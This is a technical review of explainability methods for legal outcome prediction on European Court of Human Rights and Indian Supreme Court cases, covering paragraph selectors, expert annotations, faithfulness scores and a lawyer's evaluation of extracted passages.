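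In these cases, the silver rationales covered 31% of the paragraphs and the gold ones 36%. The silver rationales usually omitted some of the lawyer's paragraphs and included others he had not chosen, such as a statement that a national court had rejected the applicant's allegations. Judges may mention such a fact for technical reasons even though it doesn't support the allegation. The dataset also has fewer silver rationales than its size suggests. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) count 2,770 cases with silver rationales in the version they used.

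### Training a paragraph selector

Chalkidis and colleagues built a select-then-predict model that works in four steps:

1. A small version of BERT, trained on legal text, encodes each paragraph separately. Two more layers then mix information between paragraphs.
2. A selector gives each paragraph a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become 1 in the mask, and the others become 0.
3. The network sets the unselected paragraphs to zero and combines the rest into a single list of numbers, taking the largest value at each position.
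4. From this list, a predictor computes a probability for each of 40 articles.

The threshold in the second step would normally block the gradients. During training, they therefore skip it and adjust the scores directly.

Because all 40 articles share one mask, the mask does not show which paragraph supports which allegation. Cases in the test set average 1.7 allegations, so readers would often have to match the paragraphs to the articles themselves.

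Four penalties can guide the selector. The first controls the length of the rationale. If N is the number of paragraphs, z_i the mask value of paragraph i and T the intended share of selected paragraphs, then

sparsity = |T − (1/N) × Σ z_i|

Chalkidis and colleagues set T, the target share of paragraphs to select, to 0.3, which is about the share that the silver rationales cover. In a case with 20 paragraphs, selecting either four or eight gives a penalty of 0.1, because the selected shares (0.2 and 0.4) each differ from T by 0.1. Without this penalty, the selector kept about 90% of the paragraphs.

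The continuity penalty is the one that Lei and colleagues used for words, divided by the number of places where a switch could occur:

continuity = 1/(N − 1) × Σ |z_i − z_{i−1}|, summed from i = 2 to N

Penalizing switches between selected and unselected text is less useful for paragraphs of facts, which make sense by themselves and follow the order of events instead of importance. For example, a text of 20 paragraphs might describe a beating in paragraph 5 and the medical report in paragraph 14. Selecting only these two takes four switches, for a penalty of 4/19, or 0.21. Selecting everything from 5 to 14 halves the penalty, and selecting the whole text removes it.

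The penalty did not improve agreement with the silver rationales on development data. Mean R-precision, the share of correct paragraphs among the top k, was 39.0 without it, 34.1 with a weight of 0.01 and 23.9 with a weight of 0.1. Only the second drop exceeds the normal variation between training runs. At the higher weight, the selector also kept 49% of the paragraphs instead of 30%, perhaps because longer selections can avoid switches.

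The comprehensiveness penalty comes from Yu and colleagues, who required predictions from the leftover text to have a larger error than predictions from the rationale, by a margin h. A suitable margin is hard to choose for 40 articles, because the error has no upper limit and some articles are much easier to predict than others. Chalkidis and colleagues tried two alternatives. One compares probabilities:

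comprehensiveness penalty = average over all articles of (h − gap)

For an article that the applicant invoked, the gap is its probability given the selected paragraphs minus its probability given the remaining paragraphs. For every other article, the subtraction is reversed. The second alternative penalises similarity between the network's representations of the selected and remaining paragraphs, and needs no margin.

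Doing better than the leftovers does not make a selection the best one. Suppose three paragraphs support an allegation and the selector picks two. Only the third is among the leftovers, so the selection wins easily despite being incomplete. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore introduced singularity, which makes the selection z compete with a random selection r:

singularity = (1 − cos(z, r)) × penalty(z, r)

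The penalty can use any version of the comprehensiveness penalty, with a random selection of paragraphs, r, in place of the paragraphs the model left out. The program draws a new r for each case in every round of training, selecting about the intended share of paragraphs. The first factor reduces the penalty when the two selections overlap. If both contain six paragraphs and share three, their cosine similarity is 3/6, so the penalty is halved. If they are identical, the penalty is zero.

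Random competitors are useful because they can combine paragraphs from inside and outside the current selection, which the leftovers never do. But they are usually weak. A random six of 20 paragraphs will include all three supporting ones only about once in 57 draws. A better selection may still exist even if the current one beats these competitors.

The complete training objective is

L + λ₁ × sparsity + λ₂ × continuity + λ₃ × (comprehensiveness + L_c) + λ₄ × (singularity + L_r)

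where L, L_c and L_r are the classification errors on the selected paragraphs, the leftovers and the random selection. The last two are there because the network could otherwise satisfy the penalties by making no effort to predict from the competing texts.

### Results on allegations

The table compares five ways of training the selector, with results averaged over five runs each. All the selectors chose between 31% and 33% of the paragraphs. Micro-F1 pools the decisions about all articles. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are raw drops in the probability of the correct articles. R-precision is measured against the gold rationales.

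| Training | Micro-F1, selected paragraphs | Micro-F1, leftovers | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sparsity only** | 69.5 | 58.8 | 0.063 | 0.181 | 51.9 |
| **Sparsity and comprehensiveness (errors)** | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.069 | 0.171 | 48.9 |
| **Sparsity and comprehensiveness (representations)** | 69.8 | 59.6 | 0.043 | 0.156 | 50.9 |
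| **Sparsity and singularity (probabilities)** | 70.5 | 55.9 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 53.6 |
| **Silver rationales as training targets** | 69.2 | 56.7 | 0.053 | 0.191 | 51.4 |

For comparison, a model without a mask had a micro-F1 of 73.7 on the full text, and a random classifier had 30.8. Paragraphs chosen at random had an R-precision of 35.1.

Singularity did best on every measure, even compared with training on silver rationales. But its R-precision was only 1.7 points higher than that of sparsity alone, which had a standard deviation of 5.7 between runs. Singularity's clearer benefit may be consistency, since its standard deviation was 2.3. Oddly, both comprehensiveness penalties slightly lowered the comprehensiveness score.

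The five selectors ranked in the same order by R-precision whether they were scored against silver or gold rationales, apart from a tie on the silver ones. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that silver rationales may therefore be good enough for comparing systems. However, most of the differences were small, and the bottom two selectors swap places under F1.

The best model was nearly as good as the lawyer at identifying the articles allegedly violated, but he had marked only about half of its top-ranked paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues found that certain topics easily misled their models. The models treated references to health problems or medical examinations as support for allegations of torture, and references to appeals in higher courts as support for allegations of unlawful detention, even without concrete evidence.

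### Evidence that remains after the rationale is gone

The paragraphs selected by the singularity model score 93% of the way from the random classifier to the model without a mask, and the remaining paragraphs score 59% of the way. If the rationale contained all the evidence, the remaining paragraphs should do little better than guessing. Even always predicting the three most common articles would give a micro-F1 of only about 35, so the remaining paragraphs must contain a lot of information about the individual case.

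*Knežević v. Croatia*, a case about pre-trial detention, shows how this can happen. The model's selection included paragraphs 8, 11 and 12, which all report decisions to extend the applicant's detention. Paragraphs 7 and 9 also report extensions, but the model left them out. Someone who read only those two could still guess that the case concerned Article 5, the right to liberty.

Redundant evidence probably explains only part of the result. There are about twice as many unselected paragraphs as selected ones, and their encodings may contain information leaked from the selected ones. A paragraph can also reveal what a complaint is about without supporting the complaint. For example, a long account of appeals suggests a complaint about an unfair trial, even if nothing went wrong in those appeals.

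Searching for successive sufficient sets, as Carter and colleagues did, could show how often a case contains real alternatives. For a case with 25 paragraphs, the first sweep would take 325 runs of the model.

The lawyer's remark that part of a gold rationale may already justify an allegation also suggests redundancy, although it concerns human readers and not the model. This redundancy makes the R-precision of 53.6 hard to interpret. If the lawyer marked nine paragraphs, this score means that about five of the model's top nine were among them. Those five might include both the beating and the medical report, which could be all that a reader needs, or they might all be about medical examinations and not mention how the injuries occurred. Distinguishing these cases would require annotators to record which groups of paragraphs are enough by themselves, as has been done for some fact-checking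 data.

### When lawyers select different passages

Measuring how much lawyers differ requires annotations from more than one. Xu and colleagues had two specialists in human rights law mark individual words in 40 cases, separately for each alleged article, which gave 76 case-article pairs. The specialists also predicted each outcome themselves. In earlier work, researchers gave annotators the outcome and had them mark reasons for it, which could distort the selection when an annotator disagreed.

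The average kappa between the two specialists was only 0.24, and the values for individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one specialist marked 485 per article and the other 373. This difference in length explains little of the disagreement, because kappa would have been about 0.85 if the longer selection had included every word in the shorter one.

Word-level scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose both lawyers think the same 60-word paragraph decides a case, but one marks all of it and the other marks only the 20 words about the beating. In a case of average length, their kappa would be 0.49, although they agree about which fact matters.

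To find the causes, Xu and colleagues compared average agreement for pairs with and without certain features.

| Feature | Kappa with the feature | Kappa without it |
|---|---|---|
| **The Court's database omitted the allegation** | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| **The allegation concerned Article 6 (fair trial)** | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| **The judges were not unanimous** | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| **The Court listed the case as a key case** | 0.25 | 0.24 |

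The first two rows suggest that the specialists often disagreed about what they were being asked as well as about the answer. The database tends to record only the main allegation, so an omitted one is usually secondary, and the specialists said they needed to know which allegations were secondary. Article 6 has many parts, covering matters from the length of proceedings to the examination of witnesses, but the specialists knew only that the applicant had invoked the article. Agreement was also lower in cases with more paragraphs (correlation −0.27).

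Agreement was higher on cases that divided the judges, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues expected. They suggest that the law may have become settled since those judgments. The result could also be partly chance, because several pairs often come from the same case and are not independent.

They also report that the specialists' selections agreed more when their predictions differed (0.34 against 0.23), and infer that the specialists chose the same facts but interpreted them differently. This is plausible, but according to the paper's description of how the variable was coded, 0.34 is the figure for pairs with the same prediction. If that description is right, the selections agreed more when the predictions matched, which is unsurprising.

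A corpus of cases from the Supreme Court of India has more annotators. Five legal experts (a law professor and students) each read the same 56 cases, predicted whether the court had accepted the appeal, and marked the sentences that explained their prediction. They also ranked these sentences, from those that led directly to the decision down to background facts. Their accuracy ranged from 89% to 98%, and their predictions agreed well (kappa 0.82). These cases were easier than the European ones because the documents omitted only the final decision and kept the arguments and legal reasoning.

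The experts differed more in the scope of their explanations than in their predictions. Three gave broad explanations that covered both the applicable law and procedural questions, such as whether a lower court had jurisdiction. The other two often marked only the minimum needed to reach the decision. One of the highest overlap scores, 0.91, was between an expert with broad explanations and one with minimal ones. The score measures the shared text as a fraction of the smaller selection, so the longer explanation contained almost all of the shorter one. Two such lawyers may agree about the central reason and disagree only about how much supporting material to include.

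A sentence can also mean something different in isolation. One Indian judgment includes a sentence about the Supreme Court having accepted an appeal, but that was an earlier appeal that the court was now being asked to review, and the court rejected the new request. Highlighting that sentence would suggest the wrong outcome, even to a lawyer.

### Comparing models with experts and the Court

Models agreed with the two human rights specialists even less than the specialists agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues trained six classifiers, using three versions of BERT, to predict which alleged violations the Court would find. They used integrated gradients to extract the words that mattered most to the classifiers. Average kappas with the specialists were between 0.09 and 0.12. Giving the classifiers the text of the Convention articles raised their average F1 across articles from about 76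 to 81 but hardly changed these kappas. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models "might be right for the wrong reasons". The explanation method could also account for part of the low agreement, because integrated gradients can give very different results depending on its settings.

In a paper for a 2024 workshop on legal language processing, Staliūnaitė and colleagues addressed this problem by applying several methods to the same classifier, a version of BERT. For each article, it chose among three outcomes: the applicant did not invoke it, the Court found a violation, or the applicant invoked it but the Court found no violation. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction (2022)* calls the last two positive and negative outcomes. The classifier had an F1 of 78 on positive outcomes but only 17 on negative ones, and recognised 87 of 842 negative outcomes. The labels also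 contain some errors, as Namazov and colleagues found when they checked older ECtHR datasets.

Two of the methods score paragraphs. The first sums integrated gradients over all the tokens in a paragraph. The second, contrastive explanation, is used to show why the model predicted one outcome instead of another. It isolates the part of the model's internal representation that separates the two outcomes and measures how much masking a paragraph changes that part.

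Neither method's scores correlated much with the silver rationales. For the main classifier, the absolute correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094, while random scores reached 0.045. Correlations were similarly weak with Longformer, so BERT's input limit was not the main cause.

However, silver rationales are a poor standard for this test because they combine the Court's references for all the articles in a case, including facts that count against the applicant. There is little reason to expect any correlation for articles that the applicant never invoked. Silver rationales are still of some use, since the paragraph selector with singularity had an R-precision of 45.1 against them in the 50 annotated cases, compared with 30.2 for random paragraphs. But that model's task was quite different, because it predicted allegations and had to choose a small set of paragraphs.

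Staliūnaitė and colleagues also examined a dispute over a father's access to his daughter. The Court found a violation of Article 8, which protects family life, but not of Article 6, and the classifier correctly predicted the Article 6 outcome. The contrastive method's top paragraph fits that outcome because it says a national court dismissed the father's request after he failed to submit documents. The next paragraph says the mother refused to cooperate with supervised meetings, which seems to support his complaint. Integrated gradients favoured a paragraph about a meeting where the daughter was pleased to see him. All three facts are relevant, but together they do not show why the classifier predicted no violation.

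The third method, concept erasure, tests for the use of legal ideas instead of passages. It alters the classifier's internal representation so that a simple linear model can no longer detect a chosen concept, such as the presumption of innocence, and then measures whether predictions get worse. The researchers tested 20 concepts related to fair trials and seven types of legal argument. No erasure had a statistically significant effect on outcome prediction, and the researchers conclude that the classifier does not reliably use legal reasoning.

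The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The largest fall in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.26, which would be a serious loss if it were real. Only 735 cases had annotations for the fair trial concepts and 373 for the argument types, so the tests could easily have missed an effect. The linear model also often failed to detect a concept even before the erasure, so there may have been nothing to erase. This would still suggest that the classifier had not learned the concept in a simple form, but it could have represented it in a more complicated way.

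### From marked passages to written explanations

Recent work on Indian law has moved toward using explanations written by language models. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024) introduced a dataset with over 15,000 expert annotations for predicting and explaining judgments. *PROSLEX* (Adhikary and Sharma, 2026) provides 7,450 expert explanations for 1,623 documents, for the task of identifying relevant statutes.

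Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, use language models to write explanations with separate sections for the facts, legal issues, applicable law, reasoning and conclusion. With GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, their system had an F1 of 80.3 on the 56 Indian cases that the five experts annotated. The system first extracts and summarises the court's own determinations from the document, so the task is closer to understanding a judgment than to forecasting one.

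Nair and Anish had three practising advocates rate 25 explanations from each of four models for clarity, usefulness and how well they connected the facts to the outcome. GPT-4o mini scored highest. They used ratings because the models' explanations differed too much in form from the experts' annotations to compare automatically. The ratings are evidence of plausibility and usefulness, but not of faithfulness.

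Written explanations can still point to specific passages. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner? (2026)* asks language models to forecast whether the Court found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The prompt requires an assessment with references in the Court's style, such as "(see paragraph 12)". A program could extract these references, as with silver rationales, and compare them with the paragraphs the judges cited. Removing the paragraphs the model cited would test whether its forecast depended on them.

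## A test with legal experts on human rights cases

Namazov and colleagues measured the faithfulness of two extraction methods on European Court of Human Rights cases, then had a lawyer judge the selected passages. The lawyer read only these passages from each case and decided whether they were enough to infer that the state had violated the applicant's rights. The passages were usually not enough, even for a method with high sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. The researchers conclude that the classifier's reasons differ from a lawyer's, but broken-up passages and unreliable scores could also explain the result.

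### Correcting the labels

The classifier reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the Court found any violation. Training it requires reliable examples of cases without a violation. Chalkidis and two co-authors released a dataset in 2019 that labels 5,263 cases as non-violations, but Namazov and colleagues found that only 1,143 of these labels (22%) are correct. Most of the other cases, 3,770 of them, were inadmissible, which means that the Court rejected the application without examining the complaint, for example because it arrived too late. In others the Court did find a violation, but the labelling program missed it because of how the conclusion was worded. In the 2021 dataset behind the paragraph selector, 1,005 of the 1,045 non-violation labels are correct.

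*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how the inadmissible cases mislead a classifier. The facts of nearly all these cases began with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Their paragraph numbers were also lower, because the facts came at the start of the document instead of after a section on procedure. The F1 of a classifier trained on the 2019 data fell from 81 to 51 when the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could change the predicted label.

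For their own dataset, Namazov and colleagues downloaded about 390,000 records from the Court's public database and kept 89,000 usable English documents. With a legal expert, they designed filters to exclude inadmissible cases, cases the Court had struck off its list, and cases in which it found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all 1,573 non-violations and an equal number of violations, chosen to preserve the distribution of articles and years.

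The two classes probably still differ in length. Cases average about 2,800 tokens in the full dataset, where nine in ten are violations, but 4,300 in the balanced subset. This suggests that non-violation cases tend to be longer. Santosh and colleagues also found a length difference between the classes in the 2019 data, so a classifier may be able to use length as a legally irrelevant clue.

### The classifier and the changes to MaRC and ISR

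The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, which encoded each case in chunks and used attention to combine information across them. Its F1 was 0.77 overall, 0.76 on cases about Article 6 (fair trial) and 0.83 on cases about Article 8 (private and family life). Two alternatives, ModernBERT and a legal version of Longformer, did worse.

Namazov and colleagues extracted passages with MaRC, which optimises a mask, and ISR, which chooses among the results of several scoring methods. The original MaRC extracted evidence for the correct label. They used it to explain the predicted label instead, because the correct label isn't known when a classifier is in use. This also makes the explanation more informative when the prediction is wrong. They kept MaRC's other settings, which its inventors had chosen by looking at highlights in film reviews, so it might not produce coherent passages from court cases.

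ISR needed larger changes, since the original returns either one stretch of text or a scatter of single tokens. The new version works roughly as follows:

1. Score every token with each scoring method.
2. Slide a window across the text, one token at a time, and add up the scores inside it. Repeat this for different window lengths, from five tokens to 2.5% of the document.
3. Keep the windows that score above the average for their length, and merge those that overlap. The result is a set of separate fragments.
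4. Mask each candidate set in the full text and choose the one that shifts the classifier's output most.

The five-token minimum rules out single words, but a window can still start or stop in the middle of a sentence. The pool of scoring methods also includes random scores, so if masking a random set shifts the output most, ISR returns that set as the explanation.

### Faithfulness scores

The table compares both methods with random scores and with five of the scoring methods that ISR chooses from. The last two columns show the classifier's F1 when it receives only the selected text and when it receives everything else.

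| Method | Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1 on selected text (higher is better) | F1 without selected text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MaRC** | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| **ISR** | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| **Scaled attention** | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| **LIME** | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| **DeepLIFT** | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
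| **Attention** | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| **Random** | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC is clearly best on the two faithfulness scores. ISR is second on comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency is barely above random. The same pattern appeared in ISR's original tests, in both cases because ISR selects passages by the effect of removing them.

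MaRC got its higher scores while selecting slightly less text than ISR. On the full test set, MaRC extracted an average of 29.4 fragments per case with 17.6 tokens each, or about 520 tokens. ISR extracted 45.4 fragments of 12.6 tokens, or about 570. Namazov and colleagues suggest that F1 falls further when MaRC's text is removed because its fragments are longer, but they cover less text in total.

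The methods rank differently by F1. Attention has the best F1 on selected text, close to the 0.77 for full cases, although its normalised sufficiency is almost the same as for random text. This can happen because F1 depends only on labels, while sufficiency depends on confidence. Suppose the classifier gives "violation" a probability of 0.95 on the full case, 0.45 on blank input and 0.58 on the selected text. The label stays the same, but normalised sufficiency is only (0.58 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45) = 0.26. The opposite can happen when the classifier is uncertain, since a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the label but hardly affects the average drop.

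F1 also compares predictions with the Court's decisions, whereas the faithfulness scores use the label the classifier predicted. When that label is wrong, a faithful passage should lead the classifier to the same mistake, which lowers F1. F1 therefore measures how useful the passages are for getting the right answer, and only indirectly whether the classifier relied on them.

ROAR can produce yet another ranking of the methods because it trains new classifiers on the masked cases. Court cases often contain several accounts of the same events, so a new classifier can make up for a removed account by learning from the others.

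### How the lawyers judged the passages

The test used ten cases that neither participating lawyer knew, five about Article 6 and five about Article 8. The Court had found a violation in all of them. One lawyer read the facts of each case, knowing the article and the outcome, and selected the passages that supported the outcome. A second lawyer then judged three sets of passages for each case, one from the first lawyer, one from MaRC and one from ISR, without seeing the surrounding text.

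A lawyer judged each set of passages on two criteria. Legal support means that the passages, taken together, favour finding a violation, even if important information is missing. Legal sufficiency means that they contain more or less everything a lawyer needs to infer the violation. A team of four lawyers developed the guidelines by labelling twelve other decisions in four rounds and discussing their disagreements. Under these guidelines, the judging lawyer could look up what a pronoun referred to but otherwise had to take the text at face value. A set could pass even if irrelevant words surrounded the decisive passage.

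| Source of the passages | Article 6: sets that passed | Article 8: sets that passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer** | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| **MaRC** | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| **ISR** | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 10 |

The table gives one figure per cell because every set either passed both criteria or failed both. This is surprising, since support should be the easier criterion to meet. Perhaps the sets were all clear-cut, or perhaps the lawyer did not separate the two questions in practice. Either way, the two criteria give only one result here, so neither confirms the other.

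The first lawyer's sets show that the test was strict but passable. In seven cases that lawyer's set passed and ISR's failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two sources were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The lawyer's sets beat MaRC's five to zero, a split that would occur by chance about 6% of the time. MaRC passed in only two more cases than ISR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

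The comparison also has weaknesses that more cases would not fix. The first lawyer's passages kept their normal spelling and punctuation, but the extracted ones appeared as the classifier processes them, in lower case, with spaces around punctuation marks and a placeholder for some characters. The judging lawyer could therefore tell which sets came from a machine, and those sets were harder to read regardless of their content. There were also no sets of random passages, so it is unclear how much better than chance one or three passes out of ten would be.

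A different lawyer might have been more lenient. When two specialists marked relevant words for Xu and colleagues, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.4 on only 13 of 76 pairs of cases and articles. Judging a finished set may be easier than choosing words, but this test didn't measure how consistently lawyers do it. Namazov and colleagues say they stopped at ten cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

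### What the fragments looked like

The lawyers mainly complained that they could not understand the extracted passages. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28", and others broke off just before the important words. The table shows how the first lawyer and MaRC selected the same sentence in *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a case about a father who wanted his children returned to Spain. It also shows fragments that ISR extracted from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a family's eviction from a flat.

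| Source | Case | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer** | *Vassallo* | "the applicant filed an application for the return of the children to Spain" |
| **MaRC** | *Vassallo* | "february 2017 the applicant filed an application for the return of" |
| **ISR** | *Malayevy* | "moscow . the first applicant" |
| **ISR** | *Malayevy* | "enforcement proceedings . 18 . on 30" |

Some of ISR's fragments were more informative. In *Bul'ková v. Slovakia*, a dispute over the purchase of a flat, they included the dates when the applicant went to court, in March 1999, and when a regional court ended the proceedings, in September 2003, so a lawyer could work out how long the case had taken. But another fragment, about the constitutional court's ruling on the applicant's right to a hearing, stopped before the verb, so a reader could not tell whether the court had found a violation of that right.

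The first lawyer selected fewer, longer passages, usually whole paragraphs or large parts of them. In the ten judged cases, this lawyer's sets contained 91 fragments, compared with 108 for ISR and 168 for MaRC. MaRC also selected more text than the lawyer, 5,183 tokens against 3,959, so too little text does not explain why its sets failed. The lawyer's selections preserved the order of events, which matters especially in fair trial cases, where a violation can depend on when things happened.

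The methods behaved differently on these ten cases than on the full test set. MaRC produced more fragments than ISR in the ten cases, but ISR produced about 50% more than MaRC on the full test set. ISR averaged 10.8 fragments per case in the ten cases and 45.4 in the full set, so its sets for other cases may be even more fragmented than those the lawyer rejected.

### Why the lawyer judged whole sets

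The original guidelines included a verdict on every fragment. A fragment counted as supportive if it supported the violation in any way. Otherwise it could be relevant but unsupportive, irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory, or evidence for the opposite conclusion. Namazov and colleagues dropped this criterion because it was not informative enough.

Judging fragments separately also misses what they show together. In *Bul'ková*, the first lawyer selected one passage saying that the applicant filed a civil action on 30 March 1999 and another about a judgment on 4 February 2003. Neither event alone is evidence of an unfair trial, but the dates show that almost four years passed between them. The passages are joint parts of a rationale, so a lawyer who judged them one at a time could reject both.

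A verdict on the whole set takes such combinations into account, but does not show which fragments mattered. A set could pass because of one complete paragraph about a delay, even if the other twenty fragments were useless. A pass also does not show whether the set contains several alternative reasons or only one. To find out, the lawyer would have to judge smaller combinations too, ideally starting with the smallest so that information from a larger set could not influence later verdicts.

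### Language models as judges

Since lawyers are expensive, Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the judging lawyer. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Saul-7B-Instruct-v1, all open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are small and old by current standards. Saul had additional training on legal text. Each model received the article and the selected passages, and gave a verdict, a confidence level and a short explanation. In some runs it also received the lawyer's verdicts on four other cases about the same article. The researchers ran every prompt at three levels of randomness and took the majority verdict.

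The best kappa between a model and the lawyer was 0.29, for Llama's verdicts on legal sufficiency without examples, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.00 to 0.57). Llama approved only three of the 30 sets, all selected by the first lawyer. A judge could have reached a kappa of 0.57 by using only capital letters to tell the sets apart, approving all of the first lawyer's and rejecting all the extracted ones. Even a model with much higher agreement might therefore have learned to recognise the source of the passages instead of their legal value.

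The models' verdicts were sometimes contradictory. Without examples, both Mistral and Saul rated one of MaRC's sets as sufficient to infer a violation but not supportive of one. The lawyer dismissed ISR's fragments from *Malayevy* as "random words", but Mistral rated them as supporting a violation. Its explanation was that the eviction was unlawful and that the authorities had given inadequate reasons for it, though nothing in the fragments showed this. Saul also approved the fragments, and its explanation included a made-up story in which the applicant had inherited the flat. All three models rejected the fragments when given example verdicts.

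A tendency to fill gaps is a serious flaw in a judge of broken passages, because the judge has to notice what is missing. These results provide little evidence about whether current models have this flaw, because they are far more capable than the three tested here. Testing them would be inexpensive, but 30 verdicts from one lawyer are too few to establish that any model is a reliable substitute.

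### Is the classifier relying on irrelevant text?

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models lack genuine legal grounds for their predictions. One piece of evidence is that all 25 fragments ISR selected in *Malayevy* contain a full stop, and 14 include a paragraph number. Paragraph numbers were a strong shortcut in the 2019 data, and they could still indicate the length of a case in the new data, even though the inadmissible cases are gone.

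But ISR's fragments are poor evidence of what the classifier relied on, because, as measured by sufficiency, they preserve hardly more of the prediction than random text does. The full stops may have received high scores for technical reasons, as the marker that opens a text did in some tests on language models. A direct check would be to delete the paragraph numbers from the new test cases and see how many labels change, as Santosh and colleagues did with the older data.

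That earlier study also suggests that known shortcuts are only part of the explanation. Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers and trained their classifier to ignore the country, the length of the text and a list of words that an expert considered irrelevant. On the 2019 data, the share of the classifier's top-ranked paragraphs that an expert had also marked rose from 29.7% to 34.5%, compared with 28.2% for a random ranking. The researchers suspect that the classifier then relied on shortcuts they had not found, but integrated gradients, which they used to rank the paragraphs, may also have missed the ones the classifier relied on.

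### Did the extraction cut up good evidence?

MaRC's *Vassallo* fragment ends two words before the point where the text identifies who was supposed to return. The classifier may well have used the right sentence, with only the highlight's boundary in the wrong place. The lawyers also remarked that key terms often came immediately before or after a fragment. In two cases, MaRC's set passed and ISR's failed, although both methods were explaining the same prediction by the same classifier.

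Showing the context may make a difference. Santosh and colleagues had their expert rate highlights from 40 cases, on a scale from −2 to 2, for whether the classifier had focused on enough of the text. The average was 0.15 for the classifier trained without paragraph numbers and 0.55 for the one trained to ignore all the known shortcuts. These averages are only slightly positive, but they are better than an almost complete rejection. The comparison is only suggestive because the task and the scale were different.

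Repeating the legal test with every fragment extended to its full sentence or paragraph would show how much of the failure is due to the cuts. Random paragraphs of the same total length would be needed as a control, because any set of passages becomes more informative as it grows. If the extended sets passed and the random ones failed, the classifier was probably relying on the right parts of the text. The short fragments might still be the more faithful explanation, because a classifier does not need grammatical sentences, and the added words may help a lawyer understand the passage without having influenced the prediction.

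### Are the scores misleading?

Random fragments have a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45, so masking them removes almost half of the confidence that the full text adds over blank input. Masking them also lowers the classifier's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, close to what guessing would achieve. Random fragments are unlikely to contain that much of the evidence in a long judgment. The classifier was trained on complete cases, so it probably performs poorly on text full of gaps. If so, a method can score well by choosing the fragments whose removal disrupts the classifier most, even if they contain little evidence.

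MaRC's high scores are also partly expected, because it optimises nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. Its F1 on selected text is just 0.58, compared with 0.51 for random text, so its passages often fail to reproduce the classifier's usual performance. MaRC beats random selection by enough that it probably found some text that mattered to the classifier, but the scores cannot show how many of the 5,183 tokens in the judged cases did.

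A lawyer's finding that a passage is unconvincing doesn't show whether the classifier used it. Editing the facts would be more informative than masking them. In a case about slow proceedings, a researcher could change only the dates, so that four years become four months. If the prediction stayed the same, the classifier was not relying on the length of the delay. If it changed, a good extraction method should have highlighted those dates. LEGAL-BERT might fail such a test where a current language model would pass, so researchers would have to repeat the edits for each model they wanted to explain.
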